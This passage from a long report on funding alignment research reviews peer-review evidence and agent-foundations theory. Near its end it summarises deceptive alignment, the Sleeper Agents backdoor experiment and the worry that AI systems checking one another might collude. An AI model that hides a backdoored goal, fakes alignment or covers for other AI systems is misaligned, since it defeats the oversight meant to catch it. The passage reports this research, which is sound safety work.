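Azoulay and colleagues took the extra failures as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, and were not simply rising stars whom HHMI had spotted early. This argument is weaker than it looks because total output rose by about as much as the number of failures, so a typical paper was hardly more likely to fail than before. The large rise in top papers is better evidence that the work had changed.

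Matching can only remove differences that the researchers measured. HHMI's judges could read letters of recommendation and hear about unpublished results, so they may have recognised scientists who were about to make a discovery. Part of the 96% would then come from selection rather than the freedom HHMI gave afterwards. The appointment also brought prestige, which can itself attract citations.

This problem matters less to a funder than to an economist, because trust-based funding also succeeds when it chooses the right people. But if selection explains much of the gain, another funder can expect the same results only if it chooses people as well as HHMI does. The question is still open enough that in March 2025 UKRI, Britain's public research funder, backed a study called "People or Projects", led by Ohid Yaqub (*ESRC 070325 Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants*, 2025).

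### Whether reviewers mark down novelty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how reviewers treat new ideas. An American medical school invited short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and received 150. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored a random set of 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The researchers did not know who had written the proposals, so an applicant's reputation could not influence their scores.

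To measure novelty, the researchers had a professional librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords. They then checked whether each pair of keywords had already appeared together in the published literature. The more new pairs a proposal had, the more novel they considered it.

The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, a gap slightly larger than the standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the drop occurred among the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

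The experiment assigned evaluators at random, but the proposals still differed in more than novelty. Boudreau and colleagues therefore controlled for each proposal's topic and length, the applicant's publications and several other features. They had this information only for applicants from the host university, so the estimate comes from 689 of the 2,130 evaluations. They also could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers score novel work lower, but much weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so.

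Experts whose own work was closest to a proposal also scored it about one point lower than those whose work was most distant, probably because they noticed more of its problems. At the LTFF, by contrast, the people closest to an applicant's work were often its strongest supporters, but unlike the evaluators, they knew whose work it was.

Boudreau and colleagues compare their result with earlier evidence from NIH committees, whose members do know the applicants' names. Applicants who cited a committee member's work were more likely to win a grant, but the committees' decisions about those applicants also matched the later quality of the research more closely. The MIRI researchers who vouched for Wentworth and Kosoy may likewise have been biased in favour of agent foundations and also better than outsiders at recognising good work in it.

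In a much larger and more recent study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined renewal decisions on more than 100,000 of the NIH's standard project grants between 1980 and 2015. They counted a grant as risky if its results were extremely good or bad, if it disrupted earlier work, if the scientist had moved away from previous topics, or if the work stood out from the rest of the field. By all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates.

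The penalty was larger for new investigators, so a good record seems to protect unusual work even when a panel is supposed to be reviewing the project. A young theorist with a strange agenda would have been at a disadvantage in such a system, which supports the idea that ordinary review would have rejected some of the alignment grants. But Azoulay and Greenblatt studied an agency that funds laboratory and clinical research, and the penalty could be much larger or smaller in mathematics.

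### What review scores can predict

A funder that ignores reviewers also loses some information. Among the 137,215 standard project grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. These figures control for the applicants' publications, experience and institutions, so the reviewers had noticed something that was not on the applicants' CVs.

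NIH review scores may partly reflect judgments about the person. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) explains that reviewers score the investigator as well as the approach, significance, innovation and research environment. A reviewer who has heard an applicant speak at conferences can use that knowledge too. The scores therefore do not show how well a panel could do if it judged only the plan.

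Peer review scores are also a poor guide to how productive any single grant will be. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) re-analysed the 102,740 grants from the same data whose scores were in the top 20%. Among these, the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the grants' productivity. Both results can be true, because a small average difference is useful to an agency making thousands of grants but of little help to a funder judging one mathematician. Neither analysis covers applications that the NIH rejected, so neither can show how often reviewers turned down work that would have succeeded.

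The prediction is weak partly because reviewers disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers scored the same 25 applications, and the result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer estimate, based on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders.

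Reliability runs from 0, meaning that none of the variation in scores comes from differences between applications, to 1, meaning that all of it does. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

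Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject agreed less than general panel members did. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A funder therefore cannot expect to resolve reviewer disagreement by finding more specialists or removing a few unusually strict reviewers.

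Two of the 2016 MIRI papers had two outside reviews each. If those reviewers were about as consistent as the Norwegian ones, the average of two reviews had a reliability of only about 0.31 to 0.45, by the standard formula for combining reviewers. Open Philanthropy was right to doubt its review, though the advisors' reports and the similar verdicts on different papers made the overall result more reliable than any one pair of opinions. The same doubt applies to the opinion of the one enthusiastic reader who helped MIRI win its larger grant in 2017.

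### Averaging and the single champion

A funder with good reviewers must still decide how to combine their opinions. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of ten, and there is money for one. Proposal A gets 9, 2 and 2, and proposal B gets 5, 5 and 5. If the funder averages the scores, B wins by 5 to 4.3. If one champion is enough, and the funder goes by the highest single score, A wins by 9 to 5.

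| Rule | A | B | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.3 | 5 | B |
| Middle score | 2 | 5 | B |
| Highest score | 9 | 5 | A |
| Average plus a bonus for disagreement | 5.4 | 5 | A |

The reviewers and their opinions are the same in every row. Changing a reviewer can also change the result. If a reviewer who would give A a 5 replaces one who gave it a 2, A's average rises to 5.3 and it beats B under the averaging rule too. If a reviewer who would give A a 2 replaces the one who gave it a 9, A fails under every rule.

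The bonus in the last row comes from an experiment by Carson and colleagues. The NIH ranks applications by their average score and, with a few exceptions, funds them in that order. The economists showed experienced biomedical researchers real project summaries with invented scores from a panel of thirty, and asked them which projects should have priority.

On average, they preferred projects that divided the panel. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower for each increase of 1 in the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The variance of A's scores is about 10.9 and B's is zero, so A gains about 1.1 points and overtakes B. This is only an illustration, because it uses just three scores on a slightly different scale. Researchers whose own work was closer to a project preferred disagreement even more strongly.

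When Carson and colleagues applied the preferences of the closer experts to scores from real and simulated reviews, about 10% of funding decisions changed. The experiment measured what scientists would choose to fund, so it cannot show whether the projects they chose would have turned out better.

Alignment funders already gave weight to a single strong supporter. The LTFF and SFF both favoured applications that excited one decision-maker, and Open Philanthropy's committee averaged sums of money instead of scores, which gave enthusiasts extra weight. An agenda with one strong supporter could do well at all three and still fail to win NIH funding.

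### Golden tickets and lotteries

Some science funders have added "golden tickets" to ordinary review. Each reviewer gets one per funding round and can use it to fund a proposal that the panel might otherwise overlook (Feliciani 2026, *Wildcard in the review panel*). The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used them in one programme since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

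An earlier study, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, looked at 227 funded biomedical applications and found no link between disagreement and citations. But the sample probably contained few applications with one enthusiast and several doubters, the cases that matter most, because these seldom get funded. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoided this problem by looking at work that reviewers had rejected.

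Wang studied 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine learning conference between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes its reviewers' scores, and many of the papers later appeared elsewhere and were cited. Wang asked which rejected papers the conference should have accepted if it had a few more places, and compared several ways of choosing them against a lottery.

Choosing by average score worked best for filling extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year. Papers chosen this way ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers picked at random, compared with 5.6 points higher for papers chosen by their highest single score. Wang also tried to isolate the signal that a golden ticket is supposed to use, by favouring papers whose top score was far above their second-highest, after allowing for the average. Those papers did about as well as the random picks,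 and 7.75 points worse than those chosen by average score.

Papers with one excellent score often have a good average as well, and the highest single score lost its advantage once Wang adjusted for the average. Wang also paired rejected papers from the same year that had the same average and the same number of reviewers. Only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. Among the 698 pairs with citation data, that reviewer's support made almost no difference. If these results apply to proposals A and B, the funder should choose B.

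Wang's results may not apply to a funder looking for rare successes. Wang measured average citations, and a rule that does no better than chance on average could still find more of the few papers that change a field. At HHMI, the gain was more than twice as large for the most-cited papers as for papers in general. Wang also used ordinary scores, which reviewers can give without using anything up, whereas a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully. Wang could find later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Even so, this is the most direct test of the champion idea so far, and it doesn't support the belief that a lone enthusiast usually knows something the rest of the panel has missed.

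A more basic problem with using a champion rule to protect unusual work is that such work may not have a champion. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower scores but disagreed about them no more than about the others. Wang cites a similar result from 49 journals, although *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with 605 reviewers, found that descriptions of riskier projects produced a wider spread of scores. If three reviewers each give a strange proposal a 3, neither averaging nor a golden ticket will get it funded. A funder who trusts the applicant can still pay for it, as Habryka did with Turner's work on impact measures.

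A lottery can also fund work that nobody champions, as long as it passes a basic check. In the simplest version, reviewers remove weak proposals without ranking the rest, and the funder draws winners at random until the money runs out. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major agency to do this, in 2013, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*.

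From 2013 to 2021, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation chose some projects by jury and others by lottery from proposals that experts had already checked. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* reports that the two groups did equally well on standard measures such as publications and patent applications, and that the grantees became more diverse. This is consistent with Wang's finding that average scores beat chance, because Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including the worst.

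For alignment, a lottery would have one clear advantage over references: applicants would not need to know anybody at MIRI. But somebody would still have to decide which theories were good enough to enter, and that would be hard for the same reasons the 2016 review was. A lottery also could not give one promising researcher several years of dependable support.

### Applying the evidence to alignment

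The findings about reviewers probably apply to alignment, at least roughly. Boudreau and colleagues think evaluators misjudge very new ideas because they interpret them using what they already know, which could happen in any field. Small panels are also likely to be unreliable on alignment theory, where reviewers share fewer standards than medical researchers do. Approval or rejection by two or three experts should therefore change a funder's mind only a little.

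The size of the novelty penalty is harder to apply to alignment research. In the medical experiment, a proposal could count as novel because it combined two familiar topics for the first time, whereas Kosoy and Wentworth disagreed with most of their field about what the problem was. Reviewers might mark such work down even more, but they might also have better reasons for doing so. For example, Dewey's doubts about MIRI came from many conversations and a detailed argument, so it would be unfair to attribute them to unfamiliarity.

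HHMI's success is a weaker argument for the alignment grants because the researchers had such different track records. HHMI chose scientists who had already run laboratories and published results that others in a large field could check. When the LTFF first backed them, Turner was a doctoral student and Wentworth had little more than testimonials and forum posts. HHMI's example better supports Hubinger's later suggestion that proven researchers deserve something like tenure, though even then the alignment researchers had much shorter records, judged mostly by their own colleagues.

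HHMI also made longer commitments than the LTFF. Its investigators had years in which they would not lose their position over a failed project, and that freedom may have mattered as much as the choice of person. The LTFF trusted its applicants but often paid them for a year or less. Wentworth received five grants in under four years, including one from a private donor through the fund. With grants this short, an independent alignment researcher had less security than a typical NIH grantee. MIRI, which received general support for two or three years at a time, was closer to the HHMI model. To copy HHMI, a funder would have to commit for longer as well as trust people.

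The biggest difference is how funders learn from the results. All the studies of outcomes relied on publications, citations or patents, which are imperfect measures but independent of the funder's original opinion. Citations would be much weaker evidence about a theory of alignment, because few people work on it and many of those who do already share its assumptions. They also could not show whether the theory will help make a powerful AI system safe.

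HHMI can tolerate early failure because it can later see which scientists have done important work and stop supporting the others. Alignment funders had no agreed way to make that judgment, as the 2023 renewal of Kosoy's grant showed.

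## Agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda: what was proved and what it is good for

Researchers in both agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda have proved theorems, so we can ask exactly what they established and who has used the results.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) answers the same kind of question as "Inductive Coherence", such as how likely it is that a digit of π nobody has computed is a 7. It uses an imaginary market in mathematical statements.

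Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow but reliable program that proves theorems, adding to its list of settled statements every day. A reasoner gives a probability to every statement, including those the program has not reached. These probabilities act as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents.

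The traders in this market are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Without this limit, no reasoner could meet the criterion, because a trader with unlimited time could work out every answer before betting.

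Suppose the reasoner prices each statement "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, for a long series of digits so far out that no trader has time to compute one before the prover does. A trader can sell one share in each statement. Over ten digits it collects $5 and pays out about $1, since about one digit in ten is a 7. If it stakes only a small fraction of its money each time, it can never lose more than it started with, and its gains grow forever. If the price were 5 cents, another trader would get rich by buying. Only prices close to 10 cents prevent both kinds of trader from making endless gains.

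The reasoner can find safe prices because it can simulate the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm runs more and more of the possible traders, gives each a limited budget and merges their orders into one. It then searches for prices at which the merged order would gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. The shorter conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states the resulting theorem that, for any such prover, a computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

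The criterion implies many other properties, including that the reasoner learns logical relations before anyone proves them. Suppose a program returns a single number, and the reasoner prices "it returns 0" and "it returns 1" at 60 cents each. At most one can be true, so a trader who sells both collects $1.20 and owes at most $1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with other programs, the trader would exploit it, so the reasoner has to notice that the statements exclude each other, even when running the programs would take far too long.

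The reasoner also learns what its own current probabilities are, without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This interested MIRI because a self-improving AI system has to decide how far to rely on a later version that has thought for longer. In the limit, the reasoner's probabilities also obey the ordinary laws of probability.

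The guarantees apply only in the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a reasoner counts as a logical inductor, so it could hold absurd beliefs for the first billion days and still qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that the bounds on how soon the properties take hold are poor, that the algorithm wastes computing power, and that it does not select which questions to work on. They called their account theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

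The result is still an advance on the two papers that disappointed the reviewers in 2016, because it replaced a long list of requirements, some dating back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, with one simple condition.

### Functional decision theory

Logical induction covers what an agent should believe. MIRI also wanted a theory of what an agent should do when other people, or other programs, can predict it. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way. The agent's winnings are:

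| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, she considers only what her act would cause. Her act cannot affect her twin, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they both defect and get $1,000 each. Under functional decision theory, she instead considers which output of her decision procedure would be best. Both women use the same procedure, so if it outputs "cooperate", they each get $1,000,000.

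Cooperating can be the better choice even if the twin is an imperfect copy. If the twin's choice matches hers with probability *p*, and she takes this into account, the expected value of cooperating is $1,000,000 × *p* and that of defecting is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 50.05%.

She also cooperates under the other standard theory, evidential decision theory, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will too. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish their theory from it with a hypothetical case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. An evidential decision theorist gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although quitting cannot remove it. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion, unlike a twin, does not run or predict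 her decision procedure.

Besides the blackmail example, Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that parenthood would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not at all. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man might well not exist, so it advises him to have them. He ends up worse off than if he had followed causal decision theory. Schwarz concludes that functional decision theory does not reliably leave people better off, although that was the main argument for it.

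The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in September 2019. In his best-known example, an agent must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. Functional decision theory recommends the left box even though the agent can see the bomb, because people disposed to take that box almost never find a bomb in it and so save $100 nearly every time. MacAskill thinks that when an agent knows for certain what each option will bring, any acceptable theory must recommend the better one.

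MacAskill also denies that there is a fact about which systems run the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared the agent and her predictor to two calculators that must agree on 6288 + 1048. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. It computes the same function as ours if the minus sign marks positive numbers abroad, and otherwise a different one. If convention determines whether two systems run the same procedure, the theory's advice also depends on convention.

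Defenders reply that followers of their theory will almost never face the bomb case, and that it is misleading to judge a policy by its one failure in a trillion trillion. They also reject the charge that such problems reward people for being irrational. In their view, a problem is fair as long as the outcome depends only on predictions of what agents will do, and not on how they decide. Critics accept that it may be better to be the kind of agent who takes the left-hand box. But they deny that this makes it rational to take a box with a visible bomb in it, just as a demon who tortured rational people would not make it wise to be irrational.

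The two sides are largely answering different questions. Philosophers usually ask which act is rational for somebody already in the situation. Someone designing an AI system has to choose a procedure before the system meets any predictor, which is closer to the question Yudkowsky and Soares answer. But a designer might get much of the benefit without a new theory. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that an agent following causal decision theory would commit to the more profitable choice if she could do so before the prediction.

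MacAskill's point about the calculators is a bigger problem for a designer. Two copies of an AI model may receive different instructions, or one may have had extra training, and functional decision theory provides no way to calculate how far their decisions still depend on each other. Schwarz's complaint about supposing mathematical falsehoods also concerns a missing piece of mathematics. Until somebody supplies it, the theory is a principle with persuasive examples that cannot be programmed in general.

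### Programs that read each other's code

Agents that can prove things about each other sometimes don't need to know whether they are copies. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and others studied a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma after reading its opponent's source code. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is far from obvious what two FairBots will do against each other, because each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

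Two FairBots cooperate with each other. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to draw mathematicians into the field, gives a short version of the argument. Let *S* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". Arithmetic can prove from the programs' code that if a proof of *S* exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. So arithmetic proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*". The logician Martin Löb proved that whenever arithmetic proves a sentence of this form, it also proves *S*. A proof of *S* therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. No opponent can trick a FairBot into cooperating while the opponent defects.

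These FairBots may search for proofs for ever. Critch's 2019 theorem covers programs that only check proofs up to a fixed length, and two of these still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Nobody has worked out how high it must be for a specific proof system, and Levine lists this as an open problem. As with logical induction, the theorem guarantees good behaviour eventually but gives no point by which it must begin.

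*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) settled a match between two programs that Critch and two co-authors had left open. The first program defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the second cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Whatever the search limit, neither finds its proof, so the first defects and the second cooperates and loses.

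When the limit is high enough, each program does the opposite of its default against a copy of itself. Two suspicious programs cooperate, by the argument for FairBot. The same reasoning leads each of two trusting programs to a proof that the other will defect, so both defect.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote the definitions and theorems, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Together they produced about 159,000 lines in roughly two months. Some matches remain unresolved because one program would have to prove that another's search failed. Such a proof can be longer than the search limit, and logicians don't yet know how much longer.

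Bárász and his co-authors had shown how rational programs could escape a bad outcome by cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues treat the same cooperation as a possible danger, because developers plan to use AI systems to check one another, and systems that cooperate this reliably might cover for each other. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulated prisoner's dilemmas, programs generally cooperated more when they knew more about their opponents.

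### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's agenda starts with how agents learn. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about its surroundings and updates them as evidence arrives. The usual proofs that it will learn to act well assume that one of these hypotheses is true. Appel and Kosoy consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world is far too complex for it to represent exactly.

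Other agents make the difficulty worse. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy is on a known list. The strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it. If one player then uses that strategy, the other has to learn about a strategy they had assumed was impossible. An AI system that deals with people and other AI systems is in much the same position.

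Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. The hypothesis specifies a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and leaves open which of them applies. A household robot, for example, could use one distribution to describe how a cup falls, but allow for a range of things that the people in the kitchen might do. The hypothesis is true as long as their behaviour stays within that range, even if it follows no fixed pattern.

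The agent then judges each act by its worst expected result within the set. Suppose there are two distributions and two possible acts.

| | First distribution | Second distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent chooses B, because B guarantees 4 and A guarantees nothing. A Bayesian who thought the two distributions equally likely would value A at 5 and choose it. But infra-Bayesian agents don't have to stay this cautious, because evidence can shrink the set of distributions. If the agent learned that the first distribution applied with a probability between 45% and 60%, A would be worth at least 4.5, and the agent would switch to it.

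The same rule affects what an agent will pay for a bet. In an example from Kosoy, the agent knows only that an event's probability lies between two limits, say 40% and 60%. It will pay up to $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, and the same for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. A Bayesian's maximum prices for the two tickets would add up to $100.

Statisticians and economists had used sets of distributions and the worst-case rule for decades. Kosoy and Appel added a way of updating that keeps the agent from abandoning its own plans. The worst distribution for a plan depends on everything the plan might lead to, including events that later do not happen. An agent that forgot those events might judge a different distribution to be worst halfway through the plan and change course for no good reason.

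An infra-Bayesian agent therefore keeps counting what it would have earned if events had gone differently. Suppose one distribution gave a 50% chance of rain, and the plan would have earned 6 in dry weather. If it rains, the agent values that distribution at 3 plus half of whatever it expects to earn in the rain. It does this for every distribution in the set, takes the lowest total, and rescales the results.

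### The latest bounds

Researchers measure this kind of learner by its regret over *T* rounds, which is the reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could have guaranteed, minus the reward the learner got. If regret grows like the square root of *T*, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 after a million, ignoring constant factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

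| Work | Problem | Growth of regret | Fast enough to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Repeated choices with linear rewards | √*T* | No guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy | The same, with a smaller factor for complex hypotheses | √*T* | No guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes of several steps among a limited number of states | √*T*, improved from *T*^(2/3) | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak | A special case of linear rewards | √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors | Yes, polynomial time |

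Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 result is the first of these for an algorithm that a computer could run in reasonable time. In their problem, a fixed linear rule restricts the average outcome of each act, but an opponent may choose any outcomes that obey it. The learner is not given the rule. It keeps a region shaped like a stretched ball that contains the combinations of acts and outcomes it has learned to expect. It picks the act with the best worst-case score, counting outcomes far outside the region as less of a threat, and repeats that act until the results no longer fit. Then it enlarges the region and chooses again.

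The learner needs about log *T* such enlargements and loses about √*T* between each one and the next. Kosoy and Pathak's earlier version repeated each act for a fixed number of rounds, even after the results had clearly stopped fitting. Its regret grew like *T*^(2/3), which over a million rounds is about 10,000 instead of 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √*T*. Apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can do better on this problem.

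Small changes make the problem intractable. If the possible outcomes form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent instead of a ball, finding the best act is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P equals NP. In another example, learning the rule is hard, even though finding the best act is easy for somebody who knows it. The efficient result covers a narrow case, and Kosoy and Pathak call it a small step towards what alignment would need.

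These bounds are also easier to achieve than they may sound, because they compare the learner's reward with a guaranteed reward. A learner whose true hypothesis is very vague can have zero regret and still do badly, because even somebody who knew the hypothesis could guarantee very little. The choice of comparison is reasonable, since earlier researchers had proved that competing with the best act in hindsight can take exponentially long in problems of this kind. Appel and Kosoy also point out that several hypotheses may be true at once, and that a good learner does about as well as the most informative of them allows.

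### A working agent

Nobody had built an infra-Bayesian learning agent until May 2026, almost six years after Kosoy and Appel introduced the theory. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested one on very small problems. In the most informative experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the 70% machine also had a chance of taking away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a specific one.

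| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct guess | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, guess of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct guess | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent when its designers' guess was badly wrong, but the agent did about 39 points worse because of it when the world was almost always safe. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how often designers guess that badly. A Bayesian agent with an accurate estimate did as well as the cautious agent or better in both kinds of world, except that it had a few catastrophes in the safe one.

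The paper's title rather overstates what its experiments show. In another test, one machine paid out between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%, and an unknown mechanism could change the odds at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine. It beat Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its beliefs evenly would have made the same choice. The infra-Bayesian agent would also have stayed with the second machine if the first had kept paying more, which is sensible against a mechanism rigged against the agent but wasteful otherwise.

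The agent also did well at Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize. The agent left the smaller prize whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which was the best policy for the sums involved. But Aryal and colleagues had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that the theory can express such problems, but it is little evidence of whether an agent could discover that somebody was predicting it.

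A predictor can also handle partial knowledge without using sets of distributions. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a sequence in which every second digit repeats the one before it and the rest follow no computable rule. The classic ideal predictor, which weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity, can fail to learn this pattern. Kusum proves that a similar predictor learns it if it can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described in 2015. Programs can ask the oracle how other programs with the same oracle will behave, and it answers at random when any definite answer would create a paradox.

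Kusum's predictor therefore learns from an incomplete hypothesis without using sets or worst cases. But it does not choose actions, and no ordinary program can reproduce the oracle. At best, a program can approach the oracle's answers, with no way to tell at any point how close it is.

### New ways of framing the problem

Some of MIRI's most cited work consists mainly of definitions and questions. In *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series of illustrated essays, Abram Demski and Garrabrant asked what changes when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same material. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, describe an agent with a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are its environment's options, and each cell holds the resulting world. The same set of worlds can fill many tables, so researchers can choose where to draw the border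 between agent and environment and compare the choices. His finite factored sets, from 2021, split a set of possible worlds into independent factors, as a chessboard's squares split into rows and columns. One variable comes before another if the factors that fix the first are among those that fix the second. This gives a notion of time without assuming a clock or causal diagram.

### What later researchers have used

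In 2016, Soares hoped that MIRI's record would eventually make its work easier to judge. The clearest sign since then that outsiders value this work is a paper from Google. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that count themselves as part of the world they predict, and cites MIRI's *Embedded Agency* for the idea. One of its co-authors, Marcus Hutter, invented AIXI, the ideal agent that Dewey mentioned in 2017 as the nearest thing to a useful theory of this kind.

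Standard methods treat an agent's behaviour as separate from its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's own choices become evidence about what similar agents will do. The researchers use reflective oracles, which they call a landmark construction, to deal with Alice and Bob's difficulty. An oracle lets an agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents of its own kind. Kosoy and Pathak count this as progress but still regard the general problem as unsolved.

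Dewey said in 2017 that he knew of no AI researchers who had studied MIRI's theory closely and thought well of it. That is no longer a fair description of the field, at least for reflective oracles and embedded agency. But the Google team did not adopt functional decision theory. Their agents cooperate with a twin because choosing to cooperate is evidence that the twin will too. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, one of the two theories that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to replace. Infra-Bayesianism has spread less widely. Its main theorems still come from Kosoy and her collaborators, and the team that built its first working agent came out of a mentoring programme for new researchers.

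Agent foundations has had more influence through its vocabulary. In 2019 Hubinger, Garrabrant and three co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its developers were rewarding, much as evolution produced people who use contraception. They called the task of preventing this "inner alignment", and used "deceptive alignment" for when such a system behaves well during training so that nobody will change it. *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant also co-wrote, had raised the same worry about parts of an agent working against the whole.

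Both terms are now common in alignment research, including research on large language models. Hubinger later moved to Anthropic, where he led the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*. His team trained language models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment grew out of an idea with roots in agent foundations, but the 2019 paper argued informally and did not depend on logical induction or any other theorem in the programme. The influence came from a few useful distinctions and from Hubinger, who brought them to Anthropic.

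The study also changed how people test models more than how they train them. There is no documented case of a leading developer training a model with logical induction, functional decision theory or an infra-Bayesian update. Work like Google's may be the most plausible route to one. Meulemans and colleagues observe that today's AI agents begin as models that predict text, including their own actions, which makes them somewhat like the agents in the theory. Developers then usually treat the predictor as only a starting point and train it further by rewarding whatever worked in the past. The Google team proposes that agents keep using their predictions to plan for a future in which other agents are also learning. So far, though, the team's guarantees concern ideal agents that no computer could run.

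## Natural abstractions: the claims, the proofs and the critics who checked them

Wentworth often presented his early mathematics as proof sketches. The best evidence about its quality comes from a few researchers, most of them sympathetic to his aims, who worked through it in detail. They found large gaps in 2023 and a false theorem in 2025.

### Two claims and what they are for

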